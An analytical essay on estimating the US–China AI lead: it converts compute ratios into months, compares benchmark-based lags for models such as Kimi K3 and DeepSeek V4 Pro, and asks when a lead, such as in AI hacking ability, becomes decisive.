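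Some evidence suggests that methods do not spread so evenly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency over its sample period to progress that all developers shared, but finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach a given capability. A 61-fold efficiency lead would be worth more than a year by itself. That is the largest difference in the study, and two leading developers should usually differ by much less. Still, the finding is a reason to keep a wide error factor unless there is specific evidence of leaks.

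Because methods leak, the efficiency ratio also depends on how fast efficiency grows. A ratio of 1.5 corresponds to methods staying ahead for about two months when efficiency grows tenfold a year. The same two months give a ratio of 2.0 if efficiency grows 50-fold a year and 1.1 if it grows twofold. Faster growth raises the ratio but reduces the number of months a given ratio represents. These effects partly offset each other, so adjusting the ratio narrows the range of central figures from 4.2–10.0 months to 4.8–8.5 months.

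### Other people's conversions

Published conversions differ mainly because they assume different growth rates. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by about 15 a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. At that rate, the illustrative lead equals about 8.5 months instead of 5.9. Compute grows fivefold a year, so a 15-fold total implies only a threefold gain from efficiency, and Greenblatt's estimate differs from Ho's only on efficiency. Greenblatt calls the post more speculative than usual and gives the 15-fold figure in a footnote, but a threefold efficiency gain is well within the published range.

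Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, while the formula gives seven months. The article does not explain its conversion, but the result is close to what the growth of compute alone would give. At fivefold growth a year, the leader had a tenth of its present compute about 17 months ago, when its methods were also worse. A follower with that much compute today can use today's methods, at least if they leak as quickly as the article assumes, so its models should be better than the leader's were 17 months ago. The article's one to two years therefore describes the follower's lag in hardware, which is longer than the seven-month lag in capability that the formula estimates.

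The AI Futures Project forecasts a lead of three to six months, which is also longer than the formula gives. At the growth rates used here, the group's compute ratio of 1.5 to 2 converts to only 1.2 to 2.1 months. At Greenblatt's slower rate, a ratio of 2 gives three months. A six-month lead would require even slower growth or a substantial American advantage in methods, which the group does not expect.

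If *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* is right that training compute drives most progress at the frontier, all these figures are too low. In the extreme case where efficiency contributes nothing to growth, the illustrative lead equals 14 months.

### When a ratio is not a delay

The formula calculates a backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader had the effective compute that the follower has now. Policymakers often want the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower's effective compute grows from its current level to the leader's as fast as the leader's did.

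A follower whose effective compute grows half as fast would need almost 12 months to make the 6.8-fold gain that took the leader 5.9 months. After a year at those rates, the leader's advantage would have grown from 6.8-fold to 48-fold.

How long a lead lasts also depends on its source. The formula converts a twofold advantage in chips and a twofold advantage from a training trick into the same number of months, but a rival might copy the trick in weeks, while a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. In the illustrative lead, the 3.8 months from compute could therefore last much longer than 3.8 months, and the 0.8 months from post-training could disappear before the estimate is published.

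Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how dependence on the leader affects catching up. In this economic model, the follower advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader. The second source is proportional to the gap, so it fades as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops, the time to catch up is

catch-up time = original lag × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

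where u is the follower's progress from the leader's ideas divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If borrowed ideas supply 80% of the follower's progress, u is about 4 and catching up takes twice the original lag. If they supply 58%, it takes 1.5 times the lag, and at 94% it takes three times.

In Gan's main case, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan calculated the share of borrowed ideas from them, so the case is not evidence that catching up would take 12 months. The result of changing the follower's resources is more informative. With as much compute as the leader, a follower that is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. The same six-month lag can therefore take very different amounts of time to close, depending on how much the follower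 can do alone.

Catch-up time can also shrink while the gap in capability stays the same. In Gan's model, if both sides stop improving their AI models but keep adding chips, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

### What acceleration does to the months

If both sides progress twice as fast, the same ratio converts to half as many months. The illustrative lead falls from 5.9 months to 2.9, with an interval from 0.6 to 5.3, though the leader still has 6.8 times the follower's effective compute. Someone who saw only the two leads in months might wrongly conclude that the follower had caught up by three months.

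The pace of progress has already changed at least once. Epoch AI reports that the frontier on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A 7-point gap equals six months of progress at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that three measures of capability were best fitted by two straight trends, with reasoning models improving two to three times faster. A fourth showed no acceleration, and other curves fitted some of the measures nearly as well.

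Progress may have sped up again since then, at least at Anthropic, where METR estimated a doubling on well-specified tasks. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets that assessment as showing that the company had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and warns that the pace could keep compounding. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.

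This evidence does not justify halving every lead estimate. METR measured one company, and its lowest estimate, a factor of 1.1, would shorten the illustrative lead only to 5.4 months. If the growth of effective compute doubled to 3.4 OOMs a year while compute still grew fivefold, efficiency would also have to grow 500-fold a year. That is even further outside Ho's interval than the 110-fold growth that Anthropic's index scores imply. Either efficiency was previously growing less than tenfold a year, or faster gains on benchmarks do not translate into equally fast growth in effective compute. If an analyst has already raised the efficiency growth rate to reflect recent progress, halving the months as well would count the acceleration twice.

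The months can be even more misleading if only the leader accelerates. Suppose the leader advances at 3.4 OOMs a year while the follower stays at 1.7. After six months, the leader's advantage has grown from 6.8-fold to 48-fold. The backward-looking lag is still about six months, because the leader covered the extra distance at its new speed. But at its own speed, the follower would now need about 12 months to reach the leader's current position. An analyst who reported only the backward-looking lag would miss a sevenfold increase in the lead.

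Fully automated AI research could make the conversion almost useless. Greenblatt's median guess is that software progress would add 6 OOMs of effective compute in the first year after an AI company automates its research, if the company goes as fast as it can. At that rate, a 6.8-fold lead would equal about seven weeks, less time than many training runs take. Ho is more sceptical and puts the chance of 5 OOMs of software progress in a year at roughly 15%.

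## Checking the estimate against observed models

Analysts can check a lead calculated from chips against one observed in finished models. They take the follower's best model and look for the date when the leader first had one as good. This check does not use chip counts, efficiency rates or guesses about secret methods, so its errors differ from those of the calculation. Its result depends on which tests the analyst uses and how promptly each side releases its models.

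### Looking backward and looking forward

The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* measures the time from when a closed model first passes some score on a benchmark to when an open model passes the same score. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later.

Those 4.3 months are both the backward-looking lag in January 2025 and the forward-looking lag in September 2024. Nobody could have measured the forward-looking lag in September because it had not ended yet, so for a current model it is always a forecast.

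### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To compare models from different years, an analyst needs a common scale, because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of the 2025 benchmark study by Ho and colleagues, uses item response theory. This method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark, all at once, from

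expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(S − d)))

where S is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

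Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores mean anything.

In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry's Bayesian version of the index. It produces a probability distribution for each model's capability, and Epoch AI publishes the mean with a 90% interval. According to the summary on Epoch AI's *Publications* page, this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The two anchor models have no uncertainty by construction, so every other interval describes a position relative to them. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Epoch AI makes no assumptions about how capability relates to release date, developer or compute, which makes the index useful as an independent check.

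The index is least precise for the most capable models. Using a simplified version of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the first error equals under three weeks of progress and the second over three months.

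*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that the size of an ECI point, like that of an IQ point, comes from modelling assumptions. This matters little for a lag found by placing the follower between two of the leader's models, because that method needs only the order of the scores. It matters more for trend lines and forecasts, which also need the distances between scores.

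### Kimi K3: one model, several lags

American officials and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which then beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public ranking of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

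The most careful attempt to date K3 came from scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, which reports several lags for the same model:

| Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, neighbouring American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI, neighbouring American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |
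| Looking forward to Claude Mythos Preview, trend of one Chinese developer | 8.6 (Moonshot) or 8.8 (Z.ai) |
| Looking forward to Claude Mythos Preview, trend of all leading Chinese models | 11.0 |

On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. On the ECI, it scored between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released in early February and early March.

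The indexes give different results because K3 is much better at some things than others. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. Epoch AI found it much weaker at advanced mathematics. It scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where some American models score close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontier code*. scaling01 used the usual relationship between the two indexes to predict an ECI of 158.3 for K3, but the benchmark results available a day or so later gave 155.5. The 2.8-point shortfall equals more than two months of progress at 14 points a year, so it accounts for much of the difference between the two lags.

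The trend-line method smooths out the timing of individual releases. thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary ECI score lies exactly on the Chinese trend line. The American line reached that score in mid-January, about three weeks before OpenAI released a model that good, so the trend gives a slightly longer lag than a comparison of released models. On the Artificial Analysis index, the trend also gives a longer lag, but because K3 scored above the Chinese trend. The trend is the better guide to the next Chinese model if K3 was a lucky outlier, but it is out of date if K3 marked a real change of pace.

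The forward-looking figures use a higher target, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161, 5.5 points above K3. The trend of leading Chinese models would reach 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a 90% interval of about nine to 14 months. Moonshot and Z.ai have been improving faster than that trend, and their own trends would reach 161 in late December 2026.

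These lags, however, are measured from April, when Anthropic announced the model. As of July, the national trend implied that China still needed 7.7 months, and Moonshot's trend implied 5.3 months. The forward-looking lag is usually quoted without its starting date, and here the starting date changes the lag by more than three months.

All the ECI lags are less certain than they look. The score of 155.5 is an unofficial calculation from a handful of benchmarks, and its 90% interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2, which is nearly four months of progress at the recent pace. The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months reflects only the gap between two American release dates and doesn't include this error.

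### What happened next

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. K3 had scored 57 in July. The lower score presumably does not mean the new model is worse, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index between versions.

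The company has a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses it to date each open model from the day its weights became public. On this measure, K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro, which was level with Fable 5.1, was 64 days behind. Customers could already use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service 12 days before the weights came out, and counting from that date would make its lag 52 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because a month had passed without a better open model. A quoted lag is therefore close to its minimum on the day an open model is released and grows until a better one appears.

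Epoch AI put Fable at 164 on the ECI in September. If K3.1 Pro were also level with Fable 5.1 on that index, Moonshot would have passed Mythos Preview's estimated level in October, about six and a half months after the announcement. That is just below the 90% interval of 7.1 to 10.6 months that scaling01 calculated from Moonshot's trend. Even if K3.1 Pro fell as far short on the ECI as K3 did, it would be about level with Mythos Preview. This is a rough inference across two indexes, but it suggests that the July forecasts were somewhat too long for Moonshot.

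K3.1 Pro ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index but much lower on Agent Arena, which estimates how much models help from signals in users' sessions, such as praise, complaints and failed commands. There it ranked first among open models but 13th overall. The ranking is based on more than 17,500 long sessions, according to 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A rank cannot be converted into months without the other models' release dates.

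### Other published lags

Epoch AI used the ECI to estimate that Chinese models have lagged the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from four to 14. Its more recent comparison of open and closed models found that the best open models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The four-month lag therefore suggests that the frontier was moving faster than 14 points a year, so part of the apparent catching up may be due to this acceleration, which makes the same gap in points equal fewer months.

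The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the US government's AI testing body, found a longer lag, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as models released only two months earlier.

CAISI also uses item response theory, but it gives five subject areas equal weight. V4 Pro was close to the best American model in mathematics, and trailed by six or seven percentage points on two well-known tests of science and software engineering. It did far worse on three others:

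| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench, translating software between programming languages | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

These three tests carry about half the weight in V4 Pro's result, because abstract reasoning and hacking had one test each, while three mathematics contests shared one fifth of the weight. Weighting the nine tests equally would probably have given a shorter lag.

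Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and they have only limited access to the ARC-AGI-2 questions. This makes CAISI's results harder to check, but it also makes it harder for developers to train models for the tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts the widening gap CAISI found with the roughly constant one on the Artificial Analysis index. The suspicion is reasonable, since CAISI is part of the US government. Still, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. It also ran V4 Pro on its own hardware and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one test, which makes a faulty setup unlikely.

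CAISI's next result does not fit a steadily widening gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed that model, released in June, level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched a model only four months older. But CAISI left abstract reasoning out of this assessment, so the decrease from eight months to six may come partly from the change of tests.

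Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the gap that looks smallest, a 2.7% difference in user ratings between the best American and Chinese models. The ratings come from people who compare two answers and choose the better one. The percentage means little because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the ratings are around 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and on the usual scale for such ratings users would prefer the leading model about 56% of the time. This small difference in user preference cannot show how long the follower would need to match the leader on tasks that few users try.

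### Training for the test

If the follower tunes its models to benchmarks more than the leader does, the observed lag is shorter than the real one. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, and that the ECI may therefore understate the gap.

The best evidence comes from comparing public with private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* uses about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Restricting the comparison to Chinese open models made little difference for the period since mid-2024.

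Some of that difference may come from how the tests were run. To keep questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software can make a model perform slightly worse. OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath material, and some ARC-AGI questions have passed through developers' systems, which could have helped closed models. Both problems would make the gap on private tests look too long. But according to the article, the gap on real work may well be even longer than on private tests, since developers train on tasks that are easy to turn into benchmarks.

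Another way to look for tuning is to compare scores on consecutive years of the same exam. A model that finished training before the second exam cannot have seen its questions. In Artificial Analysis's tests of models up to mid-2025, Chinese models scored on average 21% lower on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 one, while Western models scored 10% lower. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and it was smaller or almost absent in results from two other testers. These results weakly support the idea that Chinese models generalise less well, and the models tested are now old.

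K3 is a counterexample. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of office work with thousands of input files, with a rating of 1,543 against 1,574. Tuning to public questions cannot explain that result. But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Its hacking results fit the usual pattern better. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 performed significantly below the latest American models.

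The public-private comparison suggests adding about four months to a lag measured on public benchmarks. Two to four months seems fairer, given the hosting problem and the result on AA-Briefcase. An analyst should add less to an ECI lag, since the index already includes some private tests.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

Every lag so far uses release dates, but a developer has a model before it releases it. The true lag is

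lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If both sides wait equally long, the delays cancel.

Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. The company might have changed the model in the meantime, so staff may not have had the finished version for the full six weeks. Fable 5, which has almost the same ECI score, came out in June. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. If so, Anthropic had this level of ability about three and a half months before the general public did.

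Outsiders know much less about delays in China. scaling01 suggests that American developers test for safety more thoroughly and that this could add about a month to the gap. If Moonshot had released K3 as soon as it was finished and American developers usually waited six weeks, the ECI lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months would become 5.8 to 6.7 months.

Mythos Preview has no effect on K3's backward-looking lag. K3 scores well below it, so that lag depends on when an American developer first had a model at K3's level, which was before February. Counting from 24 February instead of 7 April does lengthen the forward-looking lag, from 11 months to more than 12. If Anthropic or OpenAI had a still better model in private, the target was too low and no outsider could calculate the forward-looking lag.

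In July, scaling01 argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably finished GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 but were holding them back because of legal uncertainty about releasing models with dangerous abilities. Both models were available by September, which fits the argument but does not prove that either was ready in July. Models that a company never releases are a bigger problem, because no later release shows that they existed.

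### Why a large lead in compute gives a short lag

Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that America has a lead of six to nine months in models and about seven times as much computing capacity. Other counts put the capacity ratio at nine or ten. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as surprised that closed models did not pull further ahead of open ones, given the difference in compute.

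A large compute multiple can amount to a short lead in time when methods improve quickly. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, a sevenfold lead is worth 6.0 months and a tenfold lead 7.1. Without any growth in efficiency, the same leads would be worth 14 and 17 months. Fast progress in methods is therefore enough to reconcile Wang's two numbers. It also means that a growing compute lead may be hard to see in the models, because doubling the ratio adds only about two months, which is less than the uncertainty in K3's ECI score.

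But a country does not train a model. Between leading developers the compute ratio is more like 3.5, which is worth only 3.8 months. Most observed lags are longer than that, so at this level the question is reversed: why are Chinese models as far behind as they are? The conversion formula can be run backward to find what each lag implies:

| Observed lag | Implied ratio of effective compute | Implied American advantage apart from compute |
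|---|---|---|
| K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, 1.2 to 1.6 months | 1.5 to 1.7 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| K3 on the ECI, neighbouring models, 4.4 to 5.3 months | 4.2 to 5.6 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| K3 on the ECI, trend lines, 6.1 months | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro according to CAISI, 8 months | 14 | 3.9 |
| Open models on private tests, 8 to 10 months | 14 to 26 | 3.9 to 7.4 |

The last column is the implied ratio divided by 3.5. It includes the effects of better methods, data and post-training, minus whatever the follower gains by copying. A value below 1 means the Chinese developer made better use of its compute. Depending on the benchmark, Moonshot appears either twice as efficient as its American rivals or less efficient than them.

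The lead of 5.9 months calculated in the earlier example agrees well with the ECI results. This is only modest support for the calculation, because its 80% interval of 1.2 to 10.6 months is consistent with every lag in the table.

Dividing chips among many companies also matters because some companies use them less successfully. According to scaling01, Google had fallen behind the leading Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index by July 2026. Yet at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind alone was using more than half as many chips as ChinaTalk counted for all Chinese developers. Raschka puts Amazon's open model Ergo, released in December 2026, 175 days behind the frontier, compared with 64 days for K3.1 Pro. The American chip total therefore includes chips owned by companies that are not at the frontier, and these chips don't add to the American lead in models.

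Copying and distillation certainly help Chinese developers, but it is hard to tell from the lags how much. scaling01 finds that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have been rising faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, and considers distillation one possible cause. Other possible causes are that developers can see from the leader which directions work, that they can target the skills in a well-known index, and that the two fastest-improving Chinese companies were selected for the comparison. The same author finds no sign on the ECI that China is catching up. If distillation were closing the gap quickly, the ECI gap would probably be shrinking too.

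The private tests and CAISI give better support to the possibility that benchmarks understate the gap. If the true lag is eight to ten months, the leading American developers would have a lead several times larger than their extra compute can explain, even after Chinese developers had copied what they could. Lambert, who thinks closed models are more robust than open ones with similar scores, writes in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that open models have always been six to 18 months behind.

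The lag is probably so short mainly because efficiency grows fast and compute is divided, which together would produce a lag of months even without any copying. How much copying shortens it further depends on the true lag, which is what public benchmarks measure least reliably. A developer could narrow the range considerably by testing K3.1 Pro and its own unreleased models on the same private tasks, but it would have commercial reasons not to publish the results.

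## Judging when a lead in effective compute becomes decisive

If the illustrative estimate is right, the leading American developer has 6.8 times the effective compute of its Chinese rival, a lead of 0.83 orders of magnitude. What the United States could do with that lead depends on whether the effective compute produces a more capable model, whether the model does useful work, and whether that work gives one country power over the other.

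Software flaws illustrate how much can separate a model's ability from useful work, and that work from power over another country. A model may be able to find a serious flaw in a common router. Using that ability means running the model on thousands of products, checking what it finds and building tools that exploit the flaws. The tools give power over another country only if that country uses the flawed products, hasn't fixed them and can't retaliate.

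Public arguments tend to go from the first step to the last and skip those in between. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic expects a government that gains a new ability to target or to find flaws to field it in "weeks, not years", and calls a lead of 12 to 24 months "enormously advantageous". Anthropic is more careful elsewhere in the paper, where it rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances fade from the argument.

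### What would count as decisive

A capability is decisive if it lets its holder force a lasting change in a rival's position before the rival can acquire the same capability or defend against it. Whether a capability is decisive therefore depends on timing and on the rival, so the same model could be decisive against one country but not another.

Analysts have no agreed measure of when a lead becomes decisive. They can test AI systems' abilities on benchmarks and measure their work in hours or revenue, but the power a lead gives a country depends on how its opponent responds. No country has openly used an AI lead to subdue another, so analysts have nothing to calibrate a measure against.

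*Decisive Economic Advantage* counts an advantage as decisive if one side's income reaches 100 times the other's and the gap is still growing. Across simulations with 4,000 combinations of parameters, between 40% and 60% met both conditions, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how capital adjusted. In one pathway, the gap keeps growing even if the technology spreads fairly freely, because the richer side can build infrastructure faster than its rival can respond.

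The definition is clear enough for others to test. But the percentages depend on the parameter ranges used as inputs, and income is a poor proxy for power over a rival. The American economy is several hundred times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

### Smooth gains

In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt makes an unusually explicit guess about the first conversion: each tenfold increase in effective compute gives a developer 3 times as many copies of its AI, each running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) more skilled. SDs here measure the spread of skill among people in a profession. In a field of two million people, someone one SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone three SDs above ranks about 2,700th, and someone four SDs above ranks 63rd.

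These rates can be applied to the illustrative lead and to both ends of its 80% interval:

| Lead in effective compute | Copies | Speed | Total labour (copies × speed) | Extra skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (0.17 orders) | 1.2 times | 1.04 times | 1.3 times | 0.2 SD |
| 6.8-fold (0.83 orders) | 2.5 times | 1.2 times | 3.0 times | 1.0 SD |
| 31-fold (1.49 orders) | 5.1 times | 1.4 times | 7.2 times | 1.8 SD |

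Greenblatt's rates are meant for a situation in which AI systems already match the best human researchers and software is improving very quickly, so applying them to a lead in 2026 is an extrapolation. A developer can also choose the split between copies, speed and skill, and could give up copies to get more skill.

The figure for skill rests mainly on two comparisons. On five exams with known human scores, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SD (the SAT) to 1.9 SD (AP calculus), averaging 1.2 SD. Greenblatt puts the difference in effective compute at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 SD per order of magnitude. In the second comparison, each step from OpenAI's o1-preview to o1 to o3 improved performance in competitive programming and mathematics by about 1 SD. Each step was roughly a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning alone, so this is weaker evidence of what a tenfold lead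 in total effective compute would bring.

Two other sources of evidence suggest much larger gains. One training run of the Go program AlphaGo Zero implies 2 to 4 SD per order of magnitude, and data on human brains imply 2 to 6. One SD of brain volume is about 12% and is associated with about 0.3 SD of IQ, so a tenfold larger brain would be 20 SDs larger and, taken literally, 6 SDs more intelligent. Greenblatt gives this evidence less weight than the record of language models, though it raises his estimate somewhat.

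Greenblatt says the 1.2 figure has "huge error bars". He suspects the SD model overstates progress near the top of the human range. An alternative based on rank assumes that each order of magnitude improves a model's position among human professionals 20-fold. This probably understates progress beyond the human range. In some fields, being far better than the best human may add little. AI research doesn't look like one of these fields, because the best researchers at a company already achieve much more than typical ones, but nobody has data from beyond the human range.

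If gains are this smooth, there is no point at which a lead suddenly becomes decisive. A developer with three times the labour and somewhat better judgement gets more done, but a rival can offset part of that by spending more or choosing its projects better. Greenblatt expects something transformative only after much larger gains. He imagines a company that starts with 20,000 AI copies, each working at 50 times human speed, which together equal a million excellent researchers. After effective compute grows by six orders of magnitude, seven times as many as in the illustrative lead, the company has the equivalent of four billion researchers, all well beyond the best humans. He thinks such a workforce would have about a 50% chance of achieving, within a year, technological progress comparable to an extreme form of atom-by-atom manufacturing.

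### Abilities that matter only past a threshold

Some abilities are of little use until they pass a threshold. For example, an attacker who gets nine tenths of the way into a network may come away with nothing. If the leader has passed such a threshold and the follower hasn't, even a small lead gives the leader a useful ability that its rival lacks.

Suppose that the follower has not reached the threshold, and that it could lie anywhere in the next R orders of magnitude above the follower's position, with every point equally likely. The chance that it lies between the two developers is then

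chance = L / R

where L is the lead in orders of magnitude. For a lead of 0.83 and a range of 5, the chance is about 17%. If better evidence narrows the range to 2 orders, it rises to about 42%. The error in the lead itself matters just as much:

| Lead | Threshold within 5 orders | Threshold within 2 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 orders | 3% | 9% |
| 0.83 orders | 17% | 42% |
| 1.49 orders | 30% | 75% |

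Different abilities could also have different thresholds. If five thresholds are placed independently within a range of 5 orders of magnitude, the chance that at least one currently lies between the follower and the leader, who are 0.83 orders of magnitude apart, is about 60%.

These probabilities apply to a single moment. If both developers keep advancing and the lead persists, the leader will cross every threshold first. At the growth rate in the earlier example, it would then be the only one with each ability for about six months. Growth of 5 orders of magnitude would take roughly three years, and the leader would almost certainly have such a period within that time if the threshold exists at all. It is harder to estimate what the leader could do in those six months.

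The assumption that every point is equally likely reflects ignorance about where the threshold lies. Nobody has shown how to predict how much effective compute a dangerous ability needs, and a developer may discover the threshold only by testing a model that has already crossed it.

### Hacking in 2026

Hacking is the best-documented candidate for a threshold. A month before announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic had written that its earlier model, Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview could do both. It wrote an attack on its own that gave a stranger full control of a FreeBSD file server. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find such attacks overnight and had a working one in the morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the improvement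 as a "step-change over previous frontier models".

Outside tests show both gradual and sudden gains. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22, which looks like steady progress. But Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

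Long chains easily produce this pattern because the reliability of each step compounds. Raising per-step reliability from 90% to 97% would increase the chance of completing all 32 steps from about 3% to 38%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore look like a threshold to anyone who cares only about the final result.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a smoother measure, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above the trend, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a one-off jump. The test was nearing the limit of what it could measure, since it had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

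The American lead over China in cyberattack ability lasted for months. In July, three months after Mythos Preview was announced, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of writing exploits, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after deliberately reducing its ability to write working exploits (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The Next Web reported that month that the reduction lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for K3. One test can't show that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview in everything. If it came close, the lead lasted about six and a half months from the announcement, or eight from the day Anthropic's staff first had the model.

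A shorter gap would fit the results of other tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two recent Chinese open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025.

There is no public sign that having a new ability to itself for half a year shifted the balance of power toward the leading country, though this seems to be the situation that lead estimates are meant to warn about. Much of the known use was defensive. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners, and Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Once a vendor repairs a flaw, no attacker can use it against updated systems, whichever country the attacker works for.

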